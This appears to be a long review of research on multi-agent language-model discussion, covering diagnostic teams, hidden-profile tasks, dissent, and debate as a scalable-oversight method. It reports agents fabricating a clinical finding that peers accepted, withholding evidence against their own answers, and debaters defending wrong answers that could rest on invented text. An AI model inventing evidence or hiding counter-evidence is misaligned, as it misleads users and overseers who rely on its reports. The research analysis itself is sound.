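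Mixed-vendor and same-vendor teams are hard to compare because a "same-vendor" team with a supervisor from another vendor is already partly mixed. On DiagnosisArena, Gemini scored 20.0% alone, but three Gemini doctors with an o4-mini supervisor scored 33.9%. Claude rose from 19.4% to 32.7% with the same arrangement. Every team finished within about four points of o4-mini's own score of 32.1%, which suggests that the supervisor supplied much of the accuracy. Yuan and colleagues tried other supervisors on the 40 hardest RareBench cases. The mixed team stayed ahead, scoring 40.0% to 42.5%, but the o4-mini doctors improved from 15.0% with an o4-mini supervisor to 32.5% with a Gemini supervisor.

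### Diagnoses rescued and lost

Yuan and colleagues also counted the cases that the mixed team gained and lost under a more lenient measure, which counted a case as right if the correct diagnosis appeared anywhere in the final list of ten, or of five for DiagnosisArena. On the 40 hardest cases, they report that the mixed team got nine right that the best single model had missed, and lost none. But in their own results the best single model got 19 cases right and the mixed team 26, a net gain of seven rather than nine, so they apparently compared the mixed team with a weaker model. In the other collections, 7% to 14% of all cases were ones that the comparison system got right and the mixed team missed. On one part of RareBench, the mixed team gained and lost the same number of cases relative to the o4-mini team.

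One patient whom the mixed team diagnosed correctly had a small jaw, a cleft palate and an abnormally shaped chest. The diagnosis was cerebrocostomandibular syndrome, a rare disorder that leaves gaps in the ribs. Working alone, o4-mini missed it, and Gemini and Claude each ranked it seventh. In the mixed team, Gemini ranked it third and identified the chest as the most specific clue. Claude kept it third, and o4-mini then moved it to first. A vote on the models' separate first choices could not have produced this diagnosis.

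Later in the transcript, Gemini discusses "multiple posterior rib gaps" as if someone had reported them, although the prompt mentions only "abnormal thorax morphology". Claude calls this a game-changing finding, and the supervisor cites it as the basis for the unanimous diagnosis. The team had reached the right answer before the detail appeared, but its certainty rested partly on evidence that one agent seems to have invented. Similarly, some physicians in Tschan and colleagues' study reported a difference between lungs that sounded the same.

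In the kidney case, the mixed team dropped a correct diagnosis that one member had ranked first. The patient had stretch marks, high uric acid and blood fats, traces of blood in the urine and failing kidneys. The answer was focal segmental glomerulosclerosis, a scarring of the kidney's filters. Alone, o4-mini ranked it first, and a team of three o4-mini doctors kept it first throughout. In the mixed team, o4-mini again ranked it first at the start, but Gemini moved it to sixth, and Claude left it out in favour of hormonal and metabolic diseases that also explained the stretch marks and blood fats. On its next turn o4-mini dropped it too, and it was not among the team's final ten diagnoses.

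The three models' discussion of this patient produced a confident list of diagnoses that left out the right one. A vote would have shown that the case was uncertain, because the models had three different first choices when working alone and would have tied. Barnett and colleagues used a rule for doctors that gives less weight to lower-ranked diagnoses. Under that rule, the right diagnosis would have tied for first place if only each model's top three counted.

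Yuan and colleagues' comparison of same-vendor and mixed teams is weak evidence that variety helps. They did not test a vote or any other pooling of the three vendors' separate answers, so the comparison cannot show that the agents had to talk to one another to benefit from variety. They do cite earlier work in which such pooling beat single models.

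## Whether a group uses what only one member knows

Models from different developers may know different things, but a group benefits only if its members share that knowledge in discussion. Sharing matters even more when members have seen different evidence, as when one doctor took the patient's history and another read the scan. Combining such facts can overturn a first hypothesis that no member alone had reason to doubt, but the group will confirm that hypothesis if it discusses only what everyone already knows.

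### A hidden profile with three members

A hidden profile is a task whose best answer appears only when members combine what each of them alone knows. Suppose three doctors must choose between diagnoses A and B, and every finding counts equally. All three know the same two findings in favour of A. Each also knows one finding in favour of B that the other two have not seen.

| | Findings for A | Findings for B | Better supported |
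|---|---|---|---|
| What each doctor knows | 2 | 1 | A |
| What the three know together | 2 | 3 | B |

If the doctors vote without discussion, they unanimously choose A, which is wrong. Discussion can lead all three to favour B, but only once each has shared their finding. If only one doctor shares hers, her colleagues now count two findings for A and two for B, while she has learned nothing and still favours A.

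Shared facts are also more likely to come up. If each doctor independently mentions any finding they know with probability 0.4, a finding that all three know comes up in 78% of discussions (1 − 0.6³). A finding that only one doctor knows comes up in 40%, and all three unshared findings come up in only 6% (0.4³).

The doctors could exchange opinions instead of findings, but they would have to combine them correctly. Suppose that A and B are equally likely at the outset, and that each finding independently doubles the odds of the diagnosis it favours. The two shared findings make A four times as likely as B, and each doctor's own finding reduces this to 2 to 1. Multiplying the three opinions gives 8 to 1 for A, because it counts the shared findings three times. The correct calculation starts from the shared odds and applies each doctor's departure from them once:

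4 × (2/4)³ = 1/2

That is 2 to 1 in favour of B, even though every doctor favoured A. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) tested this correction with three agents that each read a separate sensor. The correction gave the exact probability for all 32 patterns of readings with both of their main models.

The correction fails when facts matter only in combination. In an example from Chu and Shen, one agent knows which connector a customer ordered and another knows which was delivered. If there are two equally common types, each agent puts the chance of a match at 50% whichever type it sees, so exchanging probabilities gives neither agent new information. If they exchange the types instead, they can tell whether the connectors match. Combining probabilities gave the right answer on 44 of 60 such order checks, while passing on the facts gave the right answer on all 60.

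### What people do with unshared facts

Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the hidden profile in 1985. They gave students partial profiles of candidates for student president and had them choose a candidate in groups. The groups could have pieced together the full profiles, but they tended to choose the candidate most members had favoured at the start.

Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 studies of this kind in a 2012 meta-analysis. As *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026) summarises it, groups discussed much more shared than unshared information, and they solved hidden profiles far less often than groups that had all the facts. The bias towards shared information is weaker when groups choose among few options or have less than half an hour to talk.

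Christensen and colleagues (2000) studied this problem in medical teams. According to Radcliffe and colleagues, 24 residents, 24 first-year interns and 24 medical students discussed simulated patients with different amounts of shared and unshared information. The teams talked more about the findings that everyone knew, and they made more wrong diagnoses when the decisive findings were unshared.

Making all members say everything they know may not be enough for a group to find the best option. In Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003), participants first formed a preference from one member's share of the facts and then read a full exchange of information. Nobody could withhold a fact from them, and they had no group to conform to. Most still missed the best option because they judged the facts by their first preference.

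Suppose one of the three doctors already favours A and gives only half weight to findings against it. After hearing all the findings, she counts 2 for A and 1.5 for B, and keeps the wrong diagnosis. Part of the group's failure is therefore individual anchoring, which better sharing cannot fix. Stopping members from forming a preference before they have all the facts would help more.

### Hidden profiles for language models

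*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduced HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks. In one, four agents choose where to evacuate people. The shared facts make West City and East Town look attractive and include a mudslide on the trails to North Hill. Each agent also knows one of four facts that the others don't: the river is just below the bridge to West City, a dam upstream is about to release water, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and a fire is blocking the truck. Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, leaving North Hill.

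Across 15 models, groups were right 30.1% of the time after discussion, while single agents with all the facts were right 80.7%of the time. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, report results for more recent models. The last column of the table shows the share of the gap between partial-information and full-information accuracy that discussion closed.

| Group | Before discussion | With all the facts | After discussion | Gap closed |
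|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (three tasks) | 12.5% | 60.4% | 38.5% | 54% |
| GPT-4.1 (three tasks) | 0.8% | 73.3% | 23.3% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.7% | 98.1% | 67.1% | 59% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 9.2% | 90.7% | 38.4% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 7.7% | 95.4% | 43.1% | 40% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro almost always found the answer when it had every fact, but groups of V4 Pro agents failed more than half the time. A model that reasons well on its own can evidently still be bad at pooling facts. More discussion did not reliably help. In GPT-4.1 groups, accuracy peaked at 23.3% after 15 rounds and fell to 13.3% after 20. The gain from discussion also fell with group size, from 35 points with three agents to under one point with seven, although only five to seven tasks were available at each of those sizes.

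Li, Naito and Shirado then made every agent disclose all its facts in the first round. On 18 tasks, accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents could use the facts once they saw them, unlike most of Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's readers. Merely asking GPT-4.1 agents to share everything raised accuracy to only 46.7% on three tasks.

The tasks may partly explain this difference between agents and people. GPT-4.1 generated most HiddenBench tasks, and the researchers kept only those that it could usually solve with full information. An unshared fact may also rule out an option altogether, as the rising river does, whereas an agent can more easily discount a symptom that only makes one disease less likely.

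### Why agents keep facts back

*From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) compares people and models on a logic puzzle in which players choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. When only one member had picked a card, human groups almost always brought it up early in the discussion, while groups of models often didn't mention it at all.

An agent may keep quiet because it doesn't want to, or has not learned to, contradict the majority. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, compared what agents told the group with what they answered when told that nobody would see the reply. Let c be the probability that an agent that privately disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway, and a the probability that it then adopts that answer privately too. Let γ be the net rate at which agents that see dissent move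 towards the right answer. When nearly everyone is wrong, each round multiplies the share of agents that are privately right by

1 − ca + (1 − c)γ

The correct minority grows if this is above 1, which requires c to be below γ/(γ + a). If γ is 0.6 and a is 0.5, the threshold is about 55%. The minority then grows by 16% in a round if agents withhold their dissent 40% of the time, and shrinks by 17% if they withhold it 70% of the time.

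In experiments with nine models, discussion helped less on three of four sets of tasks as withholding rose above this threshold. The relation was unclear on the fourth, MuSiQue. When Mansuri and colleagues forced agents to always state the majority's answer, the gain from discussion nearly vanished. Forbidding this raised the gain for only one of four models, because the other three already gave the same answers in public and in private.

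The formula is based on answers, not facts, and it underestimated how often groups recovered from a wrong majority. The recoveries it missed happened when hidden clues reached the group. This supports the objection to Choi and colleagues' counting model that a good reason can influence a group more than one extra vote can.

Mansuri and colleagues also recorded which clues agents shared. Models that reason before answering tended to share evidence for their own choice and withhold evidence against it. A group's accuracy was roughly the share of rounds in which its members disclosed enough evidence, multiplied by the chance that they then answered correctly. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, disclosed enough evidence more often but was less likely to then answer correctly, and it gained more from discussion overall. In the reasoning models, an early preference apparently influenced what an agent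 told the others, so anchoring in one member could keep evidence from the whole group.

Sometimes an agent speaks, but nobody has asked it the right question. *TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) built tasks from contracts, company filings, medical papers and software, and identified a minimal set of facts that settles each one. Across eight models, success was 22.9 percentage points lower when these facts were divided among agents than when one agent had them all.

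In the finance tasks, a coordinator chose which agents spoke and asked each one a specific question. When one agent held all the necessary facts but one, nearly every agent with needed facts spoke, but the narrow questions often drew out only some of what that agent knew. Letting agents take turns without questions raised success by 31.4 points in these cases, compared with 17.8 points when each agent held one fact.

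Saying more can also make a group's decisions worse. In 44 tax problems, Park and colleagues gave long source texts to agents that held none of the necessary facts. The group succeeded 21.2% of the time. When the researchers deleted those agents' messages and reran the final decision, success rose to 68.9%.

### Facts that disappear during discussion

Agents can also mention a fact at the start and later drop it. *The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual facts through discussions of 710 moral dilemmas and 1,044 news stories. GPT-5 broke each story into short, checkable facts and marked a fact as critical if omitting it could change a reader's judgement. Each agent received some of the facts and an assigned answer to a yes-or-no question, then wrote a post defending that answer. For three rounds, the agents read one another's posts and updated their own,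 while GPT-5 checked which facts remained.

The table shows the share of critical facts that appeared in at least one agent's post. It covers only news stories, when every agent read every other agent's posts.

| Model | First posts | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 65.9% | 43.5% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 99.9% | 84.9% | 72.7% | 64.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 99.8% | 92.4% | 80.0% | 71.5% |

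Repeated rewriting explains only part of the loss. When GPT-4.1 agents revised their posts for three rounds without reading anyone else's, about 19% of the critical facts disappeared, compared with 68% in discussion. The facts that survived were more abstract than those that disappeared. Telling agents to be stubborn preserved disagreement but hardly any more facts, so a group that keeps a dissenter may still lose the dissenter's evidence.

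The procedure made it likely that some facts would be lost. After the first post, each agent's prompt contained its own previous post and the other agents' posts, but not its original list of facts. Each update had to fit into one paragraph. Agents were told to "remain your known facts as much as possible", but they could not look up a fact that everyone had left out of the previous round. A developer could prevent some of this loss by keeping the original facts in each agent's prompt.

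Wan and colleagues also tested whether groups reached worse judgements. They used moral cases on which people had agreed and which a single model had judged correctly when given all the facts. Groups misjudged 19.2% of these cases. This is a serious drop in accuracy, but because of how the cases were selected, the groups could not do better than the single model. The agents had also started with assigned opinions and partial information, so lost facts may not explain every error.

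In the main experiment, the final majority gave the same answer as the underlying model did when shown the full description of the case in 59% to 76% of cases, depending on the model, the topic and who could read whose posts. Wan and colleagues interpret this as a drift towards the model's prior view. But a group that had combined all its facts perfectly would also have tended to agree with the model's answer, so the result is consistent with either drift or good use of the evidence.

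A group can answer a question correctly even when it has lost some of the facts its members held. In *Right Answers, Wrong States* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), agents answered a question about a patient or a disaster and also reconstructed the full situation. Splitting reliable facts among the agents lowered the reconstruction score by about 34%, but lowered accuracy on the question by only 7% to 12%. The question often depended on only a few of the facts. The missing facts would matter if another agent later used the group's record to answer a different question.

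### Failing to look for new facts

In all these experiments, the group's members together had the evidence they needed, but the group lost some of it when an agent left a fact out of its post. Premature closure in the clinical sense concerns evidence that nobody has seen yet, such as the genetic results that single models in OncoRounds often failed to request.

Asking another agent a question is a small search of this kind. In one of Chu and Shen's tasks, one agent had an error code and another had the manual. When messages had to be very short, the second agent found the right entry in all 100 cases if it learned the code first, and in 74 if it had to send entries without knowing the code. Another model, Gemma-4-E4B, left the code out of its message in 32 of 50 exchanges, and asking first did not help.

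In Park and colleagues' harder condition, agents had to find the important facts in contracts, filings and other source material before sharing them, which lowered success by a further 19.9 points. For example, an agent might have to find a $5,012 payment in a long excerpt instead of receiving it as a separate fact. The excerpt was already in the agent's prompt, so the result measures how well agents pick out relevant evidence, not whether they stop requesting it too early.

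Park and colleagues also trained agents to decide when to end a discussion. Each speaker could pass the turn to another agent or stop and give the final answer, and the training rewarded only the quality of that answer. They then tested the agents on 40 finance problems in which each of four members held one necessary fact. In 37.5% of discussions before training, at least one member never spoke. After training, this fell to 17.5%, and the average score rose from 25.5% to 40.8%. On these problems, though, wider participation did not bring more of the necessary facts into the discussion, so the higher scores must have had some other cause.

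Babu and colleagues used a separate controller to manage discussions on HiddenBench. At each turn, it could have an agent challenge the leading answer, explain a disagreement or supply an unshared fact. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved every task with a controller based on fixed rules, but only 43.1% of them after plain discussion. The comparison is uneven, because the controller scores appear to come from 45 tasks and the others from all 65. The controller also tried out several moves before choosing one, which takes much more computation.

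One version of the controller could call a vote when it judged that the group had talked enough. Its average accuracy across 12 models was 80%, the same as without that option. Babu and colleagues suggest that stopping early helped small models by sparing them repetitive discussion. Their results don't show this consistently. Accuracy fell from 33.3% to 22.2% for the smallest model but rose for both DeepSeek models.

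These agents decided when to stop talking, but they could not gather new evidence. Microsoft's diagnostic panel can gather it, but Nori and colleagues did not isolate the effect of the panel's discussion, so their results cannot show whether working as a group delays or hastens closure. A direct comparison would give one agent and a group the same patient, available tests and stopping rule, and count the decisive tests that each failed to request.

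## Which procedures prevent early agreement on a wrong answer

Some of the failures in hidden-profile experiments seem to have come from the procedure, since Babu and colleagues' groups did much better when a controller managed the discussion. If a better procedure can stop groups from agreeing too early, entrenchment results from badly designed discussion rather than from discussion itself. The oldest such procedure is to make sure that someone disagrees.

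### Assigned and sincere dissent

The teams in Ke and colleagues' study included a devil's advocate, an agent assigned to argue against the leading answer. In human groups, an assigned devil's advocate seems to work less well than a member who really disagrees.

Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment that tested whether dissent affects people differently when they believe it is sincere. Each participant discussed a compensation case with what seemed to be three other people, but the researchers had written all the others' arguments in advance. Two of the others shared the participant's preference for a low payment. The third, person B, either agreed or argued for a high one. Some participants believed that this was B's own opinion, and others that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B's arguments were the same in both cases,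 so any difference in what participants thought afterwards could only come from their beliefs about B.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared a sincere minority with three kinds of devil's advocate. Participants either didn't know the advocate's real opinion, knew that it matched the assigned position, or knew that it contradicted that position. The sincere minority did better than all three advocates at stimulating solutions, judged by their number and quality. In an earlier experiment, the devil's advocate had mainly led people to think of more support for the view they already held.

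Nemeth says in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that a person who truly believes something different stimulates other people's thinking, and that nobody can really argue with someone who is pretending. Pretense can't be the whole explanation, because the devil's advocate did worse even when participants knew that the advocate believed the assigned position. People may discount an argument once they know that someone was told to make it.

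An agent prompted to object is in the same position as a devil's advocate, but the other agents don't have to know this. A developer can hide the assignment more easily than the chair of a meeting can. An experiment like the one with person B, using identical objections and changing only the label, would show whether hiding the assignment helps.

### Groups that begin in disagreement

Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, tested sincere dissent on a hidden profile. Groups of three students chose one of four candidates for a job as an airline pilot. Candidate C was the best, with seven good points and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good and six bad. But each student saw only part of this information, which showed three good and three bad points for C and four good and two bad for every rival. Most students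 therefore preferred a wrong candidate. The researchers collected these preferences privately and used them to form groups whose members initially agreed or disagreed.

| Members' first preferences | Groups that chose C |
|---|---|
| All for the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Divided among wrong candidates | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Divided, with one member for C | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Every member had all the facts | 19 of 19 (100%) |

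Disagreement helped discussions even when every member was wrong, whereas a dissenter who is wrong contributes nothing to a vote. Divided groups talked for 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the available facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups that began in agreement. The members of one unanimous group mentioned no facts and stopped once they had named the candidate they preferred and found that they agreed.

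The evidence for the rise from 7% to 26% is thin, since it rests on 14 successful groups and is barely statistically significant (p = 0.044). The rise to 62% may partly reflect ability, because students who preferred C after reading misleading information may have been better judges than the others, and the researchers could not assign that preference at random. Stasser and Titus had found no benefit from disagreement in their original experiment. The best candidate was chosen by 12% of groups with two opposed factions, compared with 24% of groups whose members had all received information favouring the same candidate. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues suspect that giving members different information had not reliably made them disagree as intended.

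A developer can easily copy the procedure of Schulz-Hardt and colleagues by collecting separate answers and then forming a group from agents that disagree. Disagreement is more likely if the models come from different vendors. If every agent gives the same first answer, none sincerely dissents, but assigning one to argue against that answer may still be better than having no dissenter, because reviews that Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite found that devil's advocates improved group decisions.

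### Anonymous rounds

In the Delphi method, experts exchange opinions without meeting. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed it in the 1950s to collect expert forecasts. Each expert answers a questionnaire alone. A coordinator sends everyone a summary of the answers, often with the reasons behind the most extreme ones, and the experts answer again without knowing who said what. After a few rounds, the coordinator takes the median or another average as the group's answer.

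Anonymity would have helped the junior residents whose senior physician dismissed their doubts about heart failure, but it does not hide which answer most people gave. A Delphi summary that reports how the answers are spread gives agents the kind of vote count that drew models towards a wrong majority in Fang and colleagues' experiment. It would probably be safer to give agents the reasons for each answer without the numbers, and to remove the labels that Choi and colleagues found harmful. Delphi also requires everyone to answer before reading anything, but in Gong and colleagues' experiment that alone did not protect agents from a wrong draft.

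### Documents, team size, roles and supervisors

Pitre and colleagues gave the same questions to versions of their agent teams that differed in one feature. Access to documents had by far the largest effect, cutting the share of wrong final answers from 74.6% to 36.4% on the two sets of questions that require linking several facts. Going from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. Explicit roles, such as sceptic or verifier, had no detectable effect. On the finance questions, teams with a calculator scored 47% to 51% without roles and 44% to 49% with them. Adding a supervisor reduced switching back and forth between answers but did not improve accuracy.

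None of the changes in team size, roles or supervision significantly altered how often groups failed after agreeing too early. Retrieval reduced these failures, but partly because it reduced failures of every kind. Among the debates that still failed, errors of agreement were more common in teams with tools. The documents probably helped mainly by supplying facts that the agents lacked. They might have helped a single agent just as much, but Pitre and colleagues did not test one.

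Correct minorities also won less often in larger groups. Pitre and colleagues' figures for all runs show that a correct minority prevailed over a wrong majority about 41% of the time in groups of three and 12% in groups of seven. The groups did not all answer the same questions, but a drop would make sense, because a lone dissenter needs to persuade one colleague to form a majority in a group of three and may need to persuade three in a group of seven.

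### A warning before the group agrees

Even without a general way to prevent premature consensus, a developer might still step in when it is about to happen. Pitre and colleagues trained a program to warn of it one round ahead, using the split between answers, the changes agents have made and the confidence they report, but not their arguments. On debates it had not been trained on, the program caught 69% of cases of premature consensus, and 60% of its warnings were right. Its overall accuracy was 66%, compared with 56% for never warning. A simple rule that warns whenever agents disagree caught 97% of cases, but only because it gave a warning in nearly every debate.

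The program would give more false alarms in a setting where premature consensus is rarer. Premature consensus occurred in 44% of the test debates, and the published figures imply that the program wrongly flagged about 36% of the rest. If only 20% of debates had the problem, about one warning in three would be right.

In this test, premature consensus was about as common in debates that ended with a right answer as in those that ended with a wrong one, so even a correct warning of it does not mean that the group is about to give a wrong answer. The warning would be useful only if it triggered an action, such as a search for evidence, that corrected more answers than it spoiled. If half of the flagged groups are heading for a right answer, the action must correct a larger share of the wrong answers than it spoils of the right ones. It would also have to work better in flagged debates than in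 randomly chosen ones, or the warning would add nothing. Pitre and colleagues suggest several actions but did not test any.

### Overturning the vote

Minority Sentinel, the method proposed by He and colleagues, runs after three models have debated for two rounds and voted. When the vote is two to one, a small program built from decision trees estimates the probability that the dissenter is right and overturns the vote if that probability exceeds a threshold.

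The program uses 22 features of the debate, including whether the dissenter kept the same answer throughout, how often agents endorsed each side's reasoning, and whether anyone in the majority had switched answers without a substantive reason. GPT-4o supplies eight of the features by grading the arguments without seeing the right answer.

The program overturned 48 of the 686 split votes, 39 rightly and nine wrongly, which raised overall accuracy from 74.3% to 76.0%. When GPT-4o read the debates and made the decision instead, it overturned 164 votes, 94 of them wrongly, and accuracy fell 1.4 points from the same 74.3% baseline. The program did better because it overturned few votes. It corrected 22% of the wrong majorities in split votes and overturned only 1.8% of the right ones.

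He and colleagues tested for harm to right answers, but their figures are probably too favourable. For each of six question sets, they chose the threshold that gave the largest gain on the same predictions they then reported. Because a very high threshold overturns almost nothing, choosing this way makes a loss on any set unlikely. A single threshold for all six sets gave a gain of 1.1 points, but they chose that threshold with hindsight too.

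The paper does not compare the system with a single agent given the same amount of computing. Each question required nine answers from three models, plus grading by GPT-4o, and the baseline was a vote after the same debate. A vote among nine separate answers might have produced as large a gain. The program also needs questions with known answers for training, and it can't help when no agent in the group is right. On about 16% of the questions, the group's vote was wrong and no lone dissenter had the right answer.

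### Choosing whose answers an agent reads

Wu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group Perspective Matters*, intervene during the debate by controlling which peers each agent reads. After each round, their system measures how similar each pair of agents' conclusions and reasoning are, on a scale from 0 to 1, and averages the two into a score e. For an agent in a group of V, whose scores with its peers add up to E, it then calculates

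uncertainty = V/(E + V)

and gives each peer a weight of e/(E + V). In a group of three, an agent with scores of 0.9 and 0.6 has an uncertainty of 3/4.5, or 67%, and its peers have weights of 20% and 13%.

A small neural network uses these numbers to decide which peers' answers each agent reads in the next round. A second network adjusts how random each agent's output is. The researchers trained both networks by rewarding correct final answers and left the language models unchanged. Neither network has direct information about which agents are right. Two agents that make the same mistake in similar words get a high score, so the networks can only learn which patterns of agreement tend to precede a correct answer.

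Withholding some answers from an agent can protect a correct minority. In one debate, three agents had to work out the number of loops in a particle physics diagram from a formula containing 1/(4π)⁶. Each loop contributes 1/(4π)², so the answer is three. One agent said three and the other two said six. For the next round, the network withheld the two wrong answers from the first agent but let the other two read its response. The first agent rechecked its reasoning and kept its answer. One of the others redid the calculation and switched to three, and the last agent switched a round later.

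The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics sets and four sets of other questions. The numbers in brackets are tokens used per question, in thousands.

| Method | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | Qwen3-8B, other | GPT-4o-mini, mathematics | GPT-4o-mini, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, vote of 16 answers | 66.6% (23.7) | 66.9% (11.9) | 59.7% (11.1) | 70.3% (9.3) |
| Standard debate | 65.3% (33.5) | 65.5% (24.3) | 56.9% (22.2) | 69.6% (19.5) |
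| Regulated debate | 72.3% (10.9) | 73.7% (7.6) | 65.1% (11.1) | 75.0% (8.4) |

Regulated debate beat a single model that used at least as many tokens by 4.7 to 6.8 points. This comparison is much stronger than the one for Minority Sentinel, but the token counts leave out training, which only regulated debate received and which required questions with known answers and about four hours on one graphics card. On the two easiest sets, GSM8K and ARC-Challenge, the difference was under two points and sometimes favored the single model. Wu and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but with those models they compared regulated debate only with other forms of debate.

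With Qwen3-8B, 12.5% to 18.3% of agents that were right but outnumbered by a wrong majority gave in under regulated debate, compared with 22.5% to 51.4% in standard debate. Agents that were wrong and outnumbered by a right majority switched more often under regulated debate, so the method did not simply make agents less likely to change their answers. But the paper doesn't give the counts behind these percentages, and groups that were right 94% of the time on GSM8K can't have produced many wrong majorities. It also doesn't report the corruption rate for initial majorities, which is what matters for the final answer.

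### Panels chosen for the patient

*One Panel Does Not Fit All* has specialists vote without discussing the case. An agent playing a senior physician reads a hospital record, accepts or rejects each diagnosis on a list, and picks three specialists to suit the patient. Each specialist separately votes to accept or reject each diagnosis, or abstains, and quotes evidence from the record. If at least two specialists vote the same way and none votes the opposite way, their verdict stands. If two or more abstain, the senior physician's first judgement stands. If specialists contradict one another, the senior physician reads their reasons and decides.

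In one case, two of the three specialists rejected a diagnosis of mastitis, an inflammation of the breast, because the patient had no abscess or signs of a wider infection. The third pointed to redness and swelling. The senior physician correctly accepted the diagnosis, reasoning that the missing signs would appear only at a later stage.

The researchers tested the panel on 2,000 records, each with six to twelve candidate diagnoses. One method they compared was a devil's advocate that challenged each proposed diagnosis but was told to leave alone any it could not fault. The table shows how often each method selected exactly the right set of diagnoses.

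| Method | Llama-3.1-70B | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 44.3% | 60.5% | 49.6% |
| One agent, vote of ten answers | 45.1% | 60.8% | 49.5% |
| Majority vote of several agents | 66.6% | 58.6% | 58.1% |
| Devil's advocate | 57.2% | 47.5% | 65.5% |
| Panel chosen for the patient | 67.1% | 63.2% | 64.2% |

These records are a fairer test of the devil's advocate than Ke and colleagues' 16 cases, because many of the first answers here were right. With Gemma, the method with a devil's advocate scored highest, 16 points above a single agent. It scored 13 points above a single agent with Llama but 13 points below one with GPT-OSS, so results from one model may not hold for another.

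The comparison between the panel and a single agent using similar computing is weak because the researchers ran every model at temperature 0, where a model gives nearly the same answer every time. Generating ten answers from the single agent therefore had little chance to help, even though it used more tokens per record than the panel (about 19,000 versus 15,500 with Llama).

The same setting makes the majority vote's score with Llama surprising. Its agents had nearly identical prompts and should have almost always agreed, yet the vote scored 22 points higher than a single agent. The most likely reason is that each voter was told to judge every diagnosis separately and remove it if the evidence was weak, while the single agent was only told to pick diagnoses from the list. One agent with the voters' instructions might have done nearly as well as the panel, which beat the vote by half a point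 and used about 2.5 times as many tokens. With GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, the panel scored 75.7% and a single agent scored 74.7%.

The paper also does not report how many right answers the panel changed to wrong ones. The researchers could easily have checked how many of the senior physician's correct first judgements the specialists or the final ruling overturned.

### When to discuss, whom to include and when to stop

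Wu and colleagues provide the best evidence that entrenchment is partly a design fault. When they changed which agents read which answers but kept the same model, correct minorities gave in less often. Roles and supervisors did not reduce premature consensus in Pitre and colleagues' teams, which suggests that the design has to change what agents read and that assigning new roles is not enough.

Developers should first collect the agents' answers separately and save discussion for questions on which the answers differ. If the agents already agree, they have little to discuss, and the computation is better used to look for evidence that none of them has read. Debate is rarely justified on easy questions, where even regulated debate hardly improved on repeated answers from one model.

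The group should include agents that give different first answers or hold different evidence, and three agents will often be enough. Assigning a critic may help or hurt, depending on the model. Before relying on one, a developer should test it on questions that the group usually gets right, because it can do the most damage there.

Agreement is a poor reason to end a discussion, because groups often agree without checking their answer, whether or not it is correct. A fixed number of rounds at least removes the incentive to agree in order to finish. A better rule might let a group answer only after it has identified the evidence most likely to change its conclusion and tried to obtain it.

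## Oversight of AI by debate and by committee

Developers can also use groups of models to supervise other models, especially on work that is too long or too difficult for people to check. Researchers call the problem of supervising such work scalable oversight. Premature closure is harmful here because developers often use the verdicts as rewards in training. If a judge accepts a bad answer too soon, the model that wrote it learns to write more answers like it.

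In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two equally capable models argue for opposing answers while a judge, either a person or a weaker model, picks the winner. They hoped that honesty would be the best strategy, because a convincing lie should be harder to tell than to refute. At the time, they had tested the idea only in a basic experiment with images of handwritten digits. In oversight by committee, several models grade or approve another model's work, and a vote or discussion combines their verdicts.

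### What assigned opposition changes

In the debates described so far, agents looked for an answer together, and any of them could end a disagreement by giving way. When a judge scores the debate, a debater gains nothing by giving way, because any points it loses go to its opponent. If one debater gets a score of r between 0 and 1, the other gets 1 − r. This removes the pressure to agree that made minorities abandon correct answers in group discussions.

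The judge can still anchor by favouring the first case it reads or the more fluent one. Debate also cannot expose a flaw that both debaters miss. If two copies of a model debate whether a program is safe to release and neither recognises a security hole, the judge will not hear about it. Many debate experiments cannot measure this risk because the researchers supply one right answer and one wrong one, so one debater always has the right answer to defend.

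### The first tests with language models

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested debate on reading comprehension in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two debaters could read a science-fiction story that the judge could not see. One defended the right answer to a question about the story, and the other defended a tempting wrong answer. They argued for three rounds, and a tool marked which of their quotations appeared in the story. In the comparison setup, a single "consultant" argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, while the judge asked questions.

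| Help for the judge | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| One consultant | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

The judge was more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, because persuasiveness helped the debater with the right answer more than the one with the wrong answer, but less accurate when consultants were more persuasive. These results support the hope that debate favors the honest side, but they depended on the quotation tool. Khan and colleagues warn that without it, a debater with the wrong answer could have invented a story to support it. Yuan and colleagues' diagnostic team had no such tool, and its members accepted rib gaps that one of them seems to have invented.

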